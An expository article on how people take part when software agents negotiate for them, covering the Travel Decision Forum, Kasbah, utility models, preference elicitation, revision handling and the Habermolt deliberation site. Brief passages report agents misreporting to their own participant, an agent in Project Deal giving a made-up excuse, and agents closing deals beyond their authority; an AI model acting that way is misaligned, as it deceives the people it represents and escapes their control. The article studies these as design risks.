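# Human participants in negotiations between software agents: revising preferences, questioning others and making the final decision

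## How people take part when agents negotiate for them

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which computer programs exchange offers on behalf of people. Work on it goes back to the 1990s, and such programs now negotiate purchases, look for meeting times and help groups agree on a shared trip or policy. A *participant* is a person whose interests such a program represents. A *representative agent* is the program that makes, judges and answers offers for one participant. The participant may still correct the agent's record of their preferences, ask why somebody else turned an offer down, and approve or refuse the final deal. An early German prototype had some version of all three, and it is small enough to describe in full.

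### The Travel Decision Forum

*Enhancing Mutual Awareness in Group Recommender Systems* (Jameson, Baldes and Kleinbauer, 2003) presents the Travel Decision Forum, a prototype group recommender system from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Group recommender systems suggest films, music or trips to several people at once. Three friends, Claudia, Tina and Ritchie, want to go on holiday together but cannot meet or talk by phone. They use the website one at a time, so whoever is logged in has to work with stored information about the other two.

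First, each friend fills in a form with a page for each broad topic. The page on health facilities, for example, lists the attributes sauna, whirlpool and beauty farm. Claudia rates every attribute on a scale from "Don't want it" to "Want it". She can see and copy the ratings her friends have already entered, and attach a short written argument to any of her own. The finished form is her *preference profile*, the record of wants and limits that her agent will act on. She can also ask the software to find the holiday in its database that best fits her ratings alone, or all three friends' ratings. If that holiday lacks nearly everything she asked for, she can adjust her ratings before any bargaining begins.

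In the second phase the friends try to agree on a single way of filling in the form that can stand for the whole group. They settle criteria and leave the choice of hotel for later, which makes sense when next winter's catalogue has not come out yet. The software takes one topic at a time:

1. An animated character, the mediator, presents a *proposal*, which here means a complete set of joint ratings for the topic. The software computes it from the three profiles with an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns several profiles into one group choice. Averaging the three ratings is the plainest such rule.
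2. Two more characters, standing in for Tina and Ritchie, accept or reject the proposal and explain why in synthesized speech.
3. Claudia responds. She can accept, change her own ratings, put forward a different proposal, or reject the proposal outright, in which case the mediator sets the topic aside for the next friend's visit.

In the simplest version of the second step, the program measures how far the proposal lies from the absent friend's stored ratings and compares that distance with a maximum the friend set beforehand, as Jameson, Baldes and Kleinbauer explained in *Two Methods for Enhancing Mutual Awareness in a Group Recommender System* (2004). Suppose the scale runs from −2 to 2 and the program adds up the differences. Tina has entered 2 for the sauna, 2 for the beauty farm and 0 for the whirlpool, and the mediator proposes 1, 0 and 0. The proposal is 3 points from her ratings,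 so her representative accepts it if her limit is 4 and refuses it if her limit is 2. Either way, the representative then names the attributes that match her ratings and the ones that do not.

If both representatives and Claudia accept, the software records the proposal and moves to the next topic. If not, Claudia can change her ratings, and the mediator then computes a new proposal and the round starts again. After she logs off, a character represents her using her profile. Ritchie logs in later, meets the representatives of Claudia and Tina, and works only on the topics that remain open. The friends need to phone or write to each other only about topics that remain unresolved after these rounds.

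Claudia can therefore make a *revision*, which is any change a participant makes to the profile after the agent has begun to use it. She has less power to *challenge*, which means to demand that another participant or agent give a reason for a claim, preference or refusal. The characters volunteer reasons, and she can set how fast and how fully they speak, but the procedure has no step for her to question Tina. The reasons she hears may also not be Tina's real ones. Jameson's *Animated User Representatives in Support of Asynchronous Group Decision Making* describes an option for owners to choose the motive their representative appears to have. Ritchie could tell his representative to mark down any proposal that favours Tina over him, while arguing as if he cared about everybody.

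The friends also differ in how they make the final decision. Claudia decides after seeing the proposal, whereas Tina set a threshold in advance, so a topic can close without her seeing the terms. In *More Than the Sum of Its Members* (2004), Jameson described Tina's arrangement as granting the representative a certain amount of authority, and noted that earlier group systems had mostly avoided the problem of the final decision. MusicFX, which chose the music in a gym, simply switched channels. Let's Browse, which recommended web pages to people sharing a screen, was designed on the assumption that one of them controlled the mouse. The Forum was more ambitious, but there is little evidence for it. Users in two small studies and several demonstrations liked the shared form and had mixed feelings about the characters, and Jameson considered it an open question how well the method would work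 in any practical setting.

### Putting numbers on wants

To judge a proposal, a program needs some way to turn a profile into a verdict. The usual tool is *utility*, a number that says how good an outcome is for a participant. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) gives the common additive form. Each issue gets a weight, the weights sum to 1, and each outcome gets a score between 0 and 1 on each issue:

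u(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + wₙsₙ(x)

Take two holidays that differ in price and location, and suppose Claudia gives price a weight of 0.6 and location 0.4.

| Holiday | Price score | Location score | Claudia's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60 |

Her agent will push for A, but a small change in the weights would reverse this. B overtakes A once the weight on price falls below about 0.55, and with equal weights A drops to 0.60 and B rises to 0.65. Few people could say confidently whether price makes up 60 or 54 percent of what they care about, which is one good reason to let them revise the profile after seeing what it leads to.

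The formula also assumes that the value chosen for one issue does not affect the utility of the others, as *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* (2020) states. People's preferences often violate this assumption. A traveller may accept a remote village only if it is cheap. Jameson gave the example of someone who wants a tennis court only if a friend in the group will play.

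A participant also needs a *reservation value*, the utility below which they are better off with no deal. If staying at home is worth 0.5 to Claudia, both holidays are better than no deal. The *surplus* is what the parties gain from a deal compared with having none. Claudia's part of it is 0.16 under A and 0.10 under B.

Tina's threshold in the Forum sets how far her representative may go without asking her. It differs from a reservation value, the worst deal she would accept, because she might well agree to something below the threshold if asked. Expressing both limits takes two numbers, which Liu (2026) uses in *Faithful Delegates?*, a benchmark for agents that bargain over refunds, bills and private sales. The agent may close a deal alone above an auto-accept threshold, must never close one below the reservation value, and must ask first in between. For example, if someone selling a bicycle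 sets the numbers at $200 and $150, the agent must check with the seller before accepting $170. Liu counts a deal at that price without approval as a breach of authority, even if the seller would have been happy with it.

### The private channel and the consent step

The seller's agent needs to know the $150 figure, but the buyer must not learn it. Liu measured how a leak affects the deal, on a scale where 0 is a deal exactly at the participant's limit and 1 is the best deal within reach. A careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70, but the same agent scored 0.00 with one added sentence disclosing the limit. This is close to a worst case because Liu scripted the other side to exploit every such disclosure, which today's language models often fail to do.

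The participant needs a *private channel*, a conversation with their own agent that the other side cannot see. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out that most negotiation benchmarks leave the user out and give the agent only a fixed description of what the person wants. Their experiments add the channel, with a language model playing the user. The user briefs the agent before the first offer, and the agent may ask questions between offers. When the agent decides to accept an offer, the user must approve the deal before it becomes binding (the *consent step*). If the user refuses, bargaining continues. If the turns run out before a deal is approved, both sides get nothing.

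The agent reads both conversations, but the user reads only the private one and so has to judge the deal on the agent's account of it. An agent is *misreporting* when it tells its own participant something that does not match the negotiation record. Claudia faces less of this risk because the Forum shows her the full proposal and everybody's ratings on one form. However, she can't keep secrets from her friends either. That is probably acceptable to people planning a holiday together, though it would not be to someone selling a bicycle.

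### One agent each, one agent for all, or a mediator

Pan and colleagues, like Liu, give each person a separate agent. This suits people with opposed interests, such as a buyer and a seller, because no single program has to hold both sides' limits. It can work badly when people share a resource. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested simulated users in four everyday settings, including a group food order and a shared computing budget. In all four, the group did worse with one agent per person than with a single agent serving everyone. The delivery company DoorDash already has a tool that lets several people's agents fill one cart.

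A single agent for everybody avoids that coordination problem but has to weigh people against each other. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, formalize the task as choosing the action with the highest weighted sum of the users' utilities, within rules about who outranks whom and who may see what. Suppose Tina weights price at 0.3 and location at 0.7. Holiday A is then worth 0.48 to her and B 0.75. If the agent counts the two friends equally, A averages 0.57 and B 0.675, so it chooses B, although Claudia preferred A. It would choose A only if Claudia's priority weight were above roughly 0.82. The priority weights are set outside this formulation, so whoever sets them makes a large part of the decision before either friend has spoken. Current models are also poorly prepared for the role. Their training data normally has a single "user" role, and Yang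 and colleagues found that leading models often failed to apply priorities consistently when users' instructions conflicted.

A neutral mediator represents nobody and can only make suggestions. The Forum has one, working alongside the representatives. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a mediator without any representatives. Pairs of people bargained by text chat over the sale of a web domain. Once they had a deal, a language model interviewed each side in confidence and drafted a replacement, which took effect only if both accepted. Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The drafts kept the same price in 73 cases and mainly added terms that the pairs' own agreements rarely contained, such as payment timing and who handles the transfer. Participants with the mediator rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, against 4.90 for those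 without one. I would not attribute all of that difference to better terms, since the comparison pairs had no interview and some people may have just enjoyed the attention.

### From rating forms to plain text

Language models removed the need for the form. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial market among the company's employees, a model interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell. The answers went into a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before it acts. A profile like this can include conditions and exceptions that a rating scale can't express. Language models also changed how agents argue. The Forum's characters built their comments from ratings and stored remarks, whereas a language model can write any reason, including a false one. One agent in the trial claimed it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new place.

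Yang and Nyarko see a further advantage in interviewing people after the first deal, when they can say what they want by then. Older negotiation software based its suggestions on numeric preferences that people had stated before bargaining, and those preferences had often changed by the end. Inspire, a web-based system, did not let people revise them at that stage. Yang and Nyarko report that 163 pairs in one Inspire study reached a deal that could still be improved, and only 21 went on to improve it. The contrast with the newer figure of 65 out of 75 is suggestive at best, because the scenarios differ and the newer figure counts acceptances rather than measured gains.

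Plain conversation may also be closer to how groups decide. In *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI*, Jannach, Delić and colleagues (2025) found almost no group recommenders in real use after more than 25 years of research. They doubt that friends will sign in to a special tool and rate genres when they could discuss the choice in a messaging app, and they propose adding an agent to the chat.

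Text instructions are harder for the participant to check, however. Claudia can scan a column of ratings and spot the wrong one, but a paragraph of instructions has no weights to check and doesn't show what it leaves out. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which agents traded books, each agent chatted with its person for five minutes and then ranked ten titles. The agent's ranking agreed with the person's own on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because of what they had never learned about the people they represented.

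## The preference profile: what the agent knows and what the person can see of it

The form of a preference profile partly determines how much the agent can learn about its participant and how much of the profile that person can check. The earliest profiles were a few numbers on a web form.

### A price range, a deadline and a curve

Kasbah was an online marketplace from the MIT Media Lab in which agents bought and sold second-hand goods. Chavez and Maes (1996) compared a selling agent to a classified advertisement that goes out and looks for buyers. The seller entered a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a date to sell by, then chose one of three curves for lowering the price from the first to the second. The seller also chose whether the agent needed approval before closing a deal and whether it sent an email when it reached one. The seller could change the prices and the date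 at any time.

Smith (1998), in *Kasbah@MIT*, a thesis on a later version open to the whole university, gives the curve as a formula. For a seller it amounts to

P(t) = D − (D − L) × ((t − t₀) / (T − t₀))ᵃ

where P(t) is the asking price at time t, D the desired price, L the lowest acceptable price, t₀ the start and T the deadline. The exponent a is 1, 2 or 3. At 1 the price falls steadily, and at 3 it stays high for most of the period and drops steeply near the end. A buyer's agent uses the mirror image and raises its offer towards a maximum.

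Chavez and Maes printed the log of one sale, which follows the formula closely. The seller's agent had 226 seconds to sell an ace of spades, and its asking price was set to fall steadily from a desired price of 100 to a minimum of 50. The buyer's agent started at 70 and could raise its offer to 110 over 286 seconds.

| Seconds elapsed | Seller's asking price | Buyer's offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 |
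| 20 | 96 | 73 |
| 58 | 87 | 78 |
| 77 | 83 | 81 |
| 96 | 79, accepted | 83 (from the formula) |

At 96 seconds the asking price was 100 − 50 × 96/226, or about 79, and the buyer's agent accepted it, though by then it would have paid 83. The seller lost the difference because the selling agent named its own price before asking for the buyer's. The choice of curve mattered more, because with an exponent of 3 the seller's price would have met this buyer's at about 89, provided the buyer had not found another card first.

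A Kasbah owner could see the whole profile and the agent's record of every conversation, including the prices other agents had named. When Chavez and Maes had a group trade playing cards for play money, most of the players knew how the agents worked, yet they were surprised and disappointed when an agent did something no person would do, such as accepting an offer while a better one was available. The agents took the first offer that met their current price. The players also did not much like setting the parameters, and many would have left even the desired price to the software. In the same way, people tell an estate agent that their house is taking a long time to sell and expect the estate agent to work out what to do about the price.

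The larger trial took place on 30 October 1996, at a Media Lab symposium for people from industry. Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues report in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace* that 171 attendees each received three objects and 50 units of play money, with a bottle of wine on sale for 70 units at the end of the day. Attendees created their agents at kiosks, in sessions of about five minutes, and got a pager message when an agent closed a deal. The three curves were now named "anxious", "cool-headed" and "frugal" ("greedy" for sellers). The team had simplified the agents after early testers seemed uncomfortable letting a program they could not predict handle a sale.

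In six hours the participants created 625 agents, and 510 of these made deals. For mugs the curves worked as intended. Ninety percent of anxious buying agents got one, paying about 45 units on average, while 65 percent of frugal ones did, paying about 25. For most other goods, however, the frugal agents had the highest success rate. One likely reason is that each person changed or deleted agents 6.5 times on average during the day, so the settings they had first chosen often did not decide the result.

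Some participants in the trial also bought more than they could pay for, because each buying agent had a maximum price for one object but none had the owner's total budget. Chavez and colleagues had considered letting an owner link several agents, so that buying any one of three objects would stop the search for the other two. They left this out because it would have taken too long to teach, whereas people could learn the profile without it in five minutes.

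Smith deliberately made the same trade-off, keeping the strategies simple so that users could fully predict their agents' actions. A seller who wanted the price to depend on the number of competing sellers had to watch the market and reset the agent by hand.

### From price ranges to weights and text

Kasbah's agents bargained over price alone. When a deal has several issues, the profile is usually a table of weights and scores from which the agent calculates an additive utility. Negotiation support systems such as Inspire used numeric preferences of this general kind. For a holiday with six issues and five options for each, six weights and 30 scores are enough to rank all 15,625 possible holidays, and the participant can read and correct each of the 36 numbers.

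The table is that small only because it treats the issues as independent. Allowing every pair of issues to interact would take 15 further tables of 25 entries each, or 375 more numbers. *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models* concludes that working out and communicating all such dependencies beforehand takes the user too much effort. Much of that effort would also be wasted, because the other side would never accept many of the combinations.

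Text handles exceptions more easily than a form. Smith wanted setting up an agent to feel like talking to a friend, and gave the example of an imaginary chat about a used Al Green CD. The buyer can only afford $7, would stretch to $9 because the record is a classic, and wants it before spring break in three weeks. Smith reduces this to a deadline, two prices and the "anxious" strategy. In Kasbah@MIT, the user translated their wishes into these settings and could see the result on the screen. When a language model interviews the participant, as in Project Deal, the text itself becomes the profile, and the model has to interpret it again each time an offer arrives. The form rules out paying $9.50 on the last day before the break, but the text leaves this open, and the buyer may not find out how the model reads it until the offer comes.

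### When another question is worth asking

Since no form of profile is complete, an agent has to decide when to ask its participant for more information. *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation* distinguishes asking before the negotiation from asking during it, and notes that some exchanges, such as energy trades between neighbours, move too fast for people to be involved. When there is time, asking during the negotiation has an advantage, because the agent then has a better idea of which deals are possible.

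But interruptions are a nuisance, and an agent can treat the nuisance as a cost in utility. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, compare that cost with the expected value of the answer:

value of a question = expected utility of the best plan after the answer − expected utility of the best plan now

The agent should ask the person a question only if the value of asking outweighs the burden. In one example, Alice's home energy system can offer a neighbour some battery capacity now, a safe deal whose utility it knows. Or it can offer energy in 15 minutes, a deal whose utility to her is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. It can ask her one question, whether the later deal is worth more than 0.75.

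If the neighbour would accept either deal, a system that doesn't ask picks the later one, which has an average utility of 0.75. A "yes" raises that average to 0.875 and a "no" lowers it to 0.625. The answer is useful only if it would change the system's choice, which depends on the utility of the safe deal.

| Utility of the safe deal | Best choice after "yes" | Best choice after "no" | Expected utility with the question | Value of the question |
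|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Later deal, 0.875 | Safe deal, 0.70 | 0.7875 | 0.0375 |
| 0.60 | Later deal, 0.875 | Later deal, 0.625 | 0.75 | 0 |

If the penalty for bothering Alice is 0.02, the system should ask her in the first case but not in the second. Although it would learn the same thing about her in both cases, in the second it would choose the later deal whatever she said.

This calculation looks one question ahead. Baarslag and Gerding (2015), in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, worked out the best sequence when the agent can keep asking. They adapted a solution by Weitzman (1979) to a puzzle about boxes with unknown prizes, where opening each box costs something. Every possible deal gets an index z, which solves

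E[max(x − z, 0)] = c

Here x is the uncertain value of pursuing the deal, allowing for the chance that the other side refuses, and c is the cost of asking about it. The index is the value of a sure alternative that would make asking and not asking equally good. The agent asks about the deal with the highest index if that index exceeds the best value it already has, then repeats the comparison.

In their example, Alice's agent is buying software near the end of a negotiation. Getting nothing is worth 0.2 to her, and each question takes 0.2 off the value of the outcome.

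| Package | Possible utility for Alice | Chance the supplier agrees | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to 1 | Certain | 0.37 |
| Second | 0.4 to 0.6 | Certain | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.325 |

The first and second packages have the same average, but the first has the higher index because its range is wider, so Alice's answer could reveal a very high value. The agent therefore asks about the first package and accepts it if her answer is above 0.325. Otherwise it asks about the third package and then proposes that one, whatever she says.

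That last question is odd because no answer to it can change what the agent does. The agent asks it because the model only allows an agent to propose or accept deals whose utility the user has confirmed. This restriction keeps the agent from agreeing to a deal worth less to Alice than her reservation value of 0.2. There is a one-in-five chance that the first package is worth less than that to her, but no chance that the third is. An agent free to propose the third package without asking could expect a utility of 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.525, while the full procedure yields about 0.35 after the deduction for asking questions. The rule does as well as it can under the restriction, but in this example the restriction lowers the expected utility by about 0.175.

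A more serious weakness is that both methods compute the value of a question from what the agent already believes. If Alice's agent is wrongly certain that she has no use for her battery tonight, it will calculate that asking her about it has no value. Baarslag and Gerding take the starting beliefs as given, from earlier negotiations or population averages, and assume that the user's answers are exact. Somebody also has to set the penalty for interrupting Alice, and a high penalty will stop the agent from asking even when it knows little. Alice has no easy way to see which questions her agent decided not to ask.

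*Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* describes the 2020 league, a competition on this problem. Each agent started with only a partial ranking of the outcomes and could ask its user for more of the ranking while it negotiated, but asking carried a penalty.

### How much language models find out

Language models can ask people about their preferences in ordinary conversation, and *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much they learn that way. The benchmark has 650 trips to plan for groups such as families and friends. One agent shares a group chat with travellers played by another language model, and each traveller has a hidden list of things they must have, prefer, would avoid or reject. Their opening messages reveal one to three of these. After that, they speak only when the agent addresses them or when a plan violates one of their strong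 preferences.

The software keeps three tables for each traveller: what they originally wanted, the agent's estimate of what they want, and what they want after any compromises they have agreed to. Comparing the second table with the third gives the share of preferences the agent has identified. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified 64 percent, the most of the nine models in the main comparison. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Max were next, with 31 percent each.

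The test is demanding because an average trip involves about 97 separate preferences and the agent has at most 15 to 25 rounds of chat, depending on difficulty. The low scores may understate what a current agent would learn from a real group, because real friends would volunteer more than these travellers do and stronger models have come out since.

A language model that graded the process, including how well the agent interacted and handled conflicts, gave GPT-5.1 85 out of 100, the second-highest mark. Yet GPT-5.1 had recorded only 31 percent of what the group wanted, so a traveller could easily come away from such a chat wrongly believing that the agent had understood them. Finding more preferences did not always lead to a much better trip. Qwen3.6-Max also found 31 percent, less than half as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its plans scored 9.66 on group utility against DeepSeek-V4-Pro's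 10.47. GPT-5.1's plans scored only 7.21. Some of the missing preferences probably made no difference to the plan, as one would expect from the value-of-information argument, though the models also differ in how well they plan.

A real travel service could show each person the agent's table of their preferences. This would be a far better check on what the agent knows than the tone of the conversation, because a missing entry is easier to notice in a list than in a chat.

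### What it means to represent someone faithfully

An incomplete profile can still be good enough. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define good representation by its results. An agent represents a person faithfully if the group's procedure, run with the agent in the person's place, leads to outcomes that are on average just as good for the participants as if the person had taken part. Their measure, slightly simplified, is

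gap = L(E[Q(outcome) | the person takes part], E[Q(outcome) | the agent takes part])

Q lists how good an outcome is for each participant, E averages over the possible outcomes, and L measures how far apart the two lists are. The score is the largest gap across all the procedures and ways of valuing outcomes under consideration, so a perfect representative scores zero.

Jarrett and colleagues contrast this with a *digital clone*, an agent that is exactly as likely as the person to say any particular thing in any situation. They argue that matching someone's words is too strict a test in some ways and too lenient in others. Suppose Claudia, Tina and Ritchie choose between two holidays, A and B, by majority vote, and Tina would vote for B and explain at length. An agent that votes for B without a word represents her perfectly, because the procedure only counts votes. Another agent writes just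 like her but votes for A one time in ten. When her friends are split, her vote decides, so this agent will sometimes send the group to the wrong place. In a longer discussion, small differences can also build up, since every reply affects what comes next.

Under this definition, whether an agent is faithful depends on the procedure. Tina's silent agent would do worse in an open discussion, where her explanation might have persuaded Ritchie. The agent is also judged against what Tina would have done herself, including her mistakes.

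To test the idea, Jarrett and colleagues used records of 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed divisive political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a statement meant to express the group's consensus, each person criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The team trained agents to write each person's criticism from the question, the person's opinion and the draft. For people who were not in the training data, they had the model revise the drafts using the agents' criticisms, then compared the revised statements with the originals.

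Their wealth tax example shows that a faithful criticism has to preserve the conditions a participant attaches to their support. The participant supported some form of the tax but feared that a severe one would drive wealthy people abroad. A trained agent built on a 30-billion-parameter model wrote a criticism that supported the draft and included the same warning. Without the training, the same model's criticism expressed doubt that there should be a tax at all. A trained agent with only one billion parameters wrote that the draft captured the nuances well, which a participant might plausibly say, but it left out the one condition this participant cared about.

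When trained agents replaced one member of the group or all of them, the final statements scored about as well for the people replaced as the original statements had. Untrained agents did clearly worse. In a second comparison, another model judged the revised statements, and when only one person was replaced, it made little difference which agent took over. Jarrett and colleagues suggest that the drafting model tends to disregard outlying criticisms. If so, an agent can pass the test because the drafting model would have disregarded the person's own criticism too, and a faithful agent would not give that person any more influence over the outcome.

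The result applies to only part of the task of representing someone, because every participant still wrote their own opinion and the agents never had to work out a person's position from scratch. A model estimated how much each participant would agree with the final statement, and nobody asked the participants. Jarrett and colleagues developed the agents to simulate group decisions and caution against using them as substitutes for human accountability.

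### Speaking for someone who no longer can

End-of-life care is a hard case for this definition because the agent would act when the person is unable to take part. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) describes four workshops in Singapore in which 15 people aged 41 to 68 trained an agent to decide whether they should receive CPR. Family members often struggle to make such decisions for a patient, and research cited in the paper found that human proxies misjudge patients' wishes in about a third of cases. One workshop participant recalled panicking in his mother's last hours and telling the doctor the opposite of what she had wanted.

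To build the profile, participants picked the daily activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and rated on two ten-point scales how much pain and how much expense they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagreed. In each scenario, they made their own choice, then saw the agent's decision and stated reasons, and wrote down what the agent had got right or wrong. The software passed these answers to GPT-4o, the language model behind the agent, for the next round.

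Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions, or 86.7 percent. In nine of those 65, though, the person had just chosen the opposite and then came to agree with the agent, so the agent's decision matched the person's own in 56 cases, or 75 percent. Even that figure overstates the profile's contribution. Going by the individual choices that Sim and colleagues list, a fixed rule of giving CPR in the first two scenarios and withholding it in the last three would have matched 53 of the 75 without using any information about the person. Such a rule can only be chosen once the results are known, but the comparison suggests that the agent's success depended a good deal on the scenarios.

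The nine reversals are hard to classify. The agent may have helped people see what their own values implied, and one participant credited it with finding words for feelings she could not express. Or it may have talked them into a decision about their own death with a fluent explanation. Jarrett and colleagues' definition cannot distinguish between the two, because it needs a fixed answer to compare the agent with, and here people changed their answers when the agent gave its reasons. When the agent had to act for real, it would not be able to ask the person.

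Participants could read the agent's reasons and change their own ratings between rounds, but they could not question the agent or edit its reasoning. Several wanted to replace the plain yes or no with conditions or percentages. Another participant, whose agent had once recommended CPR after she had refused it, said her confidence would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested the agent.

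## Revising what the agent holds

In the Singapore workshops, participants changed their ratings before anything depended on them, but in a negotiation, a participant may change a preference after the agent has already made offers based on it. The right way to handle those offers depends on why the participant changed the preference.

Suppose Claudia opens her profile halfway through the bargaining and moves the weights on price and location from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 each. The screen shows a single edit, but she could be doing any of four things:

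- The agent may have misread what she told it. In that case 0.6 was never right, and she is making a *correction*.
- She may have had a *change of mind*, say after looking at photographs of the two resorts. Then 0.6 was right until today.
- She may be making a *concession*. Price matters to her as much as before, but she will give way so that Tina agrees.
- She may be making a *strategic restatement*, which means entering a figure she doesn't believe in order to move the result. To help holiday A she would have to go up instead, and if she and Tina count equally, a claimed weight of 0.8 on price is enough to switch the choice from B to A.

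| Why Claudia edits the weight | Offers the agent made at 0.6 | Weight to start from next year |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Mistakes from the start | 0.5 |
| Change of mind | Right when the agent made them | 0.5 |
| Concession | Still match what she wants | 0.6 |
| Strategic restatement | Still match what she wants | 0.6 |

When a participant corrects part of her profile, the rest may also contain errors. If the agent misread one of her interview answers, it should check the others with her.

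A concession applies to one deal and should lapse if that deal falls through. Claudia can make one without changing her weights. With those weights at 0.6 and 0.4, holiday B is worth 0.60 to her, above her reservation value of 0.5, so she can accept it. If she records her concession as a new weight, the profile will rank B above A, and next winter the agent will look for more holidays like B. The GroupTravelBench software avoids this by storing what travellers want and what they have agreed to in separate tables.

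### Offers already on the table

The same edit can make an earlier offer the wrong one. With the old weights, A was worth 0.66 to Claudia and B 0.60, so her agent was right to propose A. With the new weights, A is worth 0.60 and B 0.65, so if Tina now accepts A, Claudia gets the holiday she likes less. Her agent may also have rejected B before the edit.

How much of this the agent can repair depends on what it has already done. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes. Searching a catalogue is *idempotent*, which here means that it changes nothing outside the agent. Creating a file is *reversible*, because deleting the file undoes it exactly. Booking a ticket is *compensable* if the agent can cancel it for a fee, and a settled payment is *irreversible*. Once the agent has taken a compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with a revision,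 they argue, a better planner or a stronger model cannot lower the cost of that revision. Only different tools or a different order of work, such as leaving the irreversible steps until last, can do that.

One rule for handling a revision is to find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, go back to just before it, undo or compensate for what followed, and plan again from there. In simulated tasks such as arranging travel, agents using this rule did about as well as agents that started over, but starting over discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps.

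An offer to Tina is compensable at best. Claudia's agent can withdraw it, but the offer has already revealed what Claudia was ready to accept. Zhai and colleagues treat an agent's own information as something a program can always roll back. That is true of Claudia's agent, but rolling back its information doesn't erase what Tina's side knows. A late revision in a negotiation can therefore do more harm than Zhai and colleagues' examples suggest.

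The agent's private work is easier to salvage. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) proposes that after a revision the agent decide whether to keep, patch or discard each earlier result. For Claudia, the agent can keep the list of available holidays and their prices, but it must recalculate the ranking and discard the draft message recommending A. On one benchmark, redoing results that were still valid made up 43 percent of the work of starting over. The paper also found that a leading model was unreliable when it made this decision one result at a time.

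Claudia also can't assume that her agent will act on a revision. In *DynaRev*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five current models on 181 web tasks in which the user's goal changes partway through. In one, the user asks for a flight from Los Angeles to Boston, then rules out overnight flights, then allows them if daytime flights cost over $150 more, and finally wants only nonstop flights. One of the five models, from DeepSeek, also judged the agents' responses right after a revision and found them suitable 67 to 69 percent of the time on average. The agents met every requirement in only 28 to 43 percent of tasks.

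Some of that failure probably has nothing to do with revisions, since the average task had about seven requirements and the web pages were hard to work with. Still, a suitable response two times in three is a poor rate for a program with the power to accept a deal. Zhang and colleagues got better results when they rewrote the instruction to include the revision and left the browser as it was, and worse results when they reset the browser. A simple safeguard for Claudia would be to have the agent show its next offer under both the old and new weights before sending it.

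### Habermolt: everything editable, little edited

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete attempt to let people revise what an agent does for them, a public debate website where agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. By May 2026 the site had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

An agent first interviews its user and keeps a *memory*, a free-text document that serves as the preference profile in every deliberation. On a schedule the user sets, the agent checks the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it knows enough. In each, it writes an *opinion* of two to four sentences for the user and ranks all the statements proposed so far. It may also propose a *statement* that the whole group could adopt. The user doesn't have to be present or even know that the deliberation exists. A user can also send the agent to a particular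 deliberation, in which case the agent first interviews them on that topic.

Users can edit all four of these at any time, ask the agent to rewrite an opinion, or withdraw it. The platform recalculates the group's statement immediately after any edit. Since a deliberation has no rounds and no automatic end, the winning statement can keep changing until the person who created the deliberation closes it.

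The platform picks the winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that organisations such as the Debian software project also use. Habermolt has hosted a deliberation on whether to ban social media for people under 15. Suppose that nine agents there rank three statements, which call for a ban, for leaving the choice to parents, and for stricter rules on how platforms design their products:

| Number of agents | First | Second | Third |
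|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ban | Parents | Design rules |
| 3 | Parents | Design rules | Ban |
| 2 | Design rules | Ban | Parents |

Six of the nine prefer the ban over leaving it to parents, seven prefer leaving it to parents over design rules, and five prefer design rules over the ban. These majorities form a cycle, so each statement loses to one of the others.

Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, resolves such circles by comparing chains of majorities. A chain's strength is the size of its smallest majority. A statement wins if its strongest chain to each other statement is at least as strong as the strongest chain back. The ban beats parents directly with a strength of 6. The strongest chain back goes from parents to design rules (7) and then to the ban (5), so its strength is 5. The chain from the ban through parents to design rules has a strength of 6, and the direct link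 back has 5. The ban therefore ranks above both and wins.

One of the four users in the top row comes back, decides that the agent got her preferences wrong, and changes its ranking to parents, design rules, ban. The three majorities become 5, 7 and 6. The chain from parents to the ban now has a strength of 6, and the chain back has a strength of 5. Her revision alone has changed the group's position to leaving it to parents, while the other eight users were away.

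The platform inserts each new statement at the median rank of every agent's list, where it stays until the agent next reviews it. Low and colleagues describe this as an unbiased starting position. That is nearly true of a long list, but rounding matters in a short one. Suppose the platform puts a fourth statement second in all nine of the original rankings. Majorities of five, six and seven then prefer it to the ban, parents and design rules respectively, so it wins before the agents have compared it with anything. If the platform puts it third, it loses to all three.

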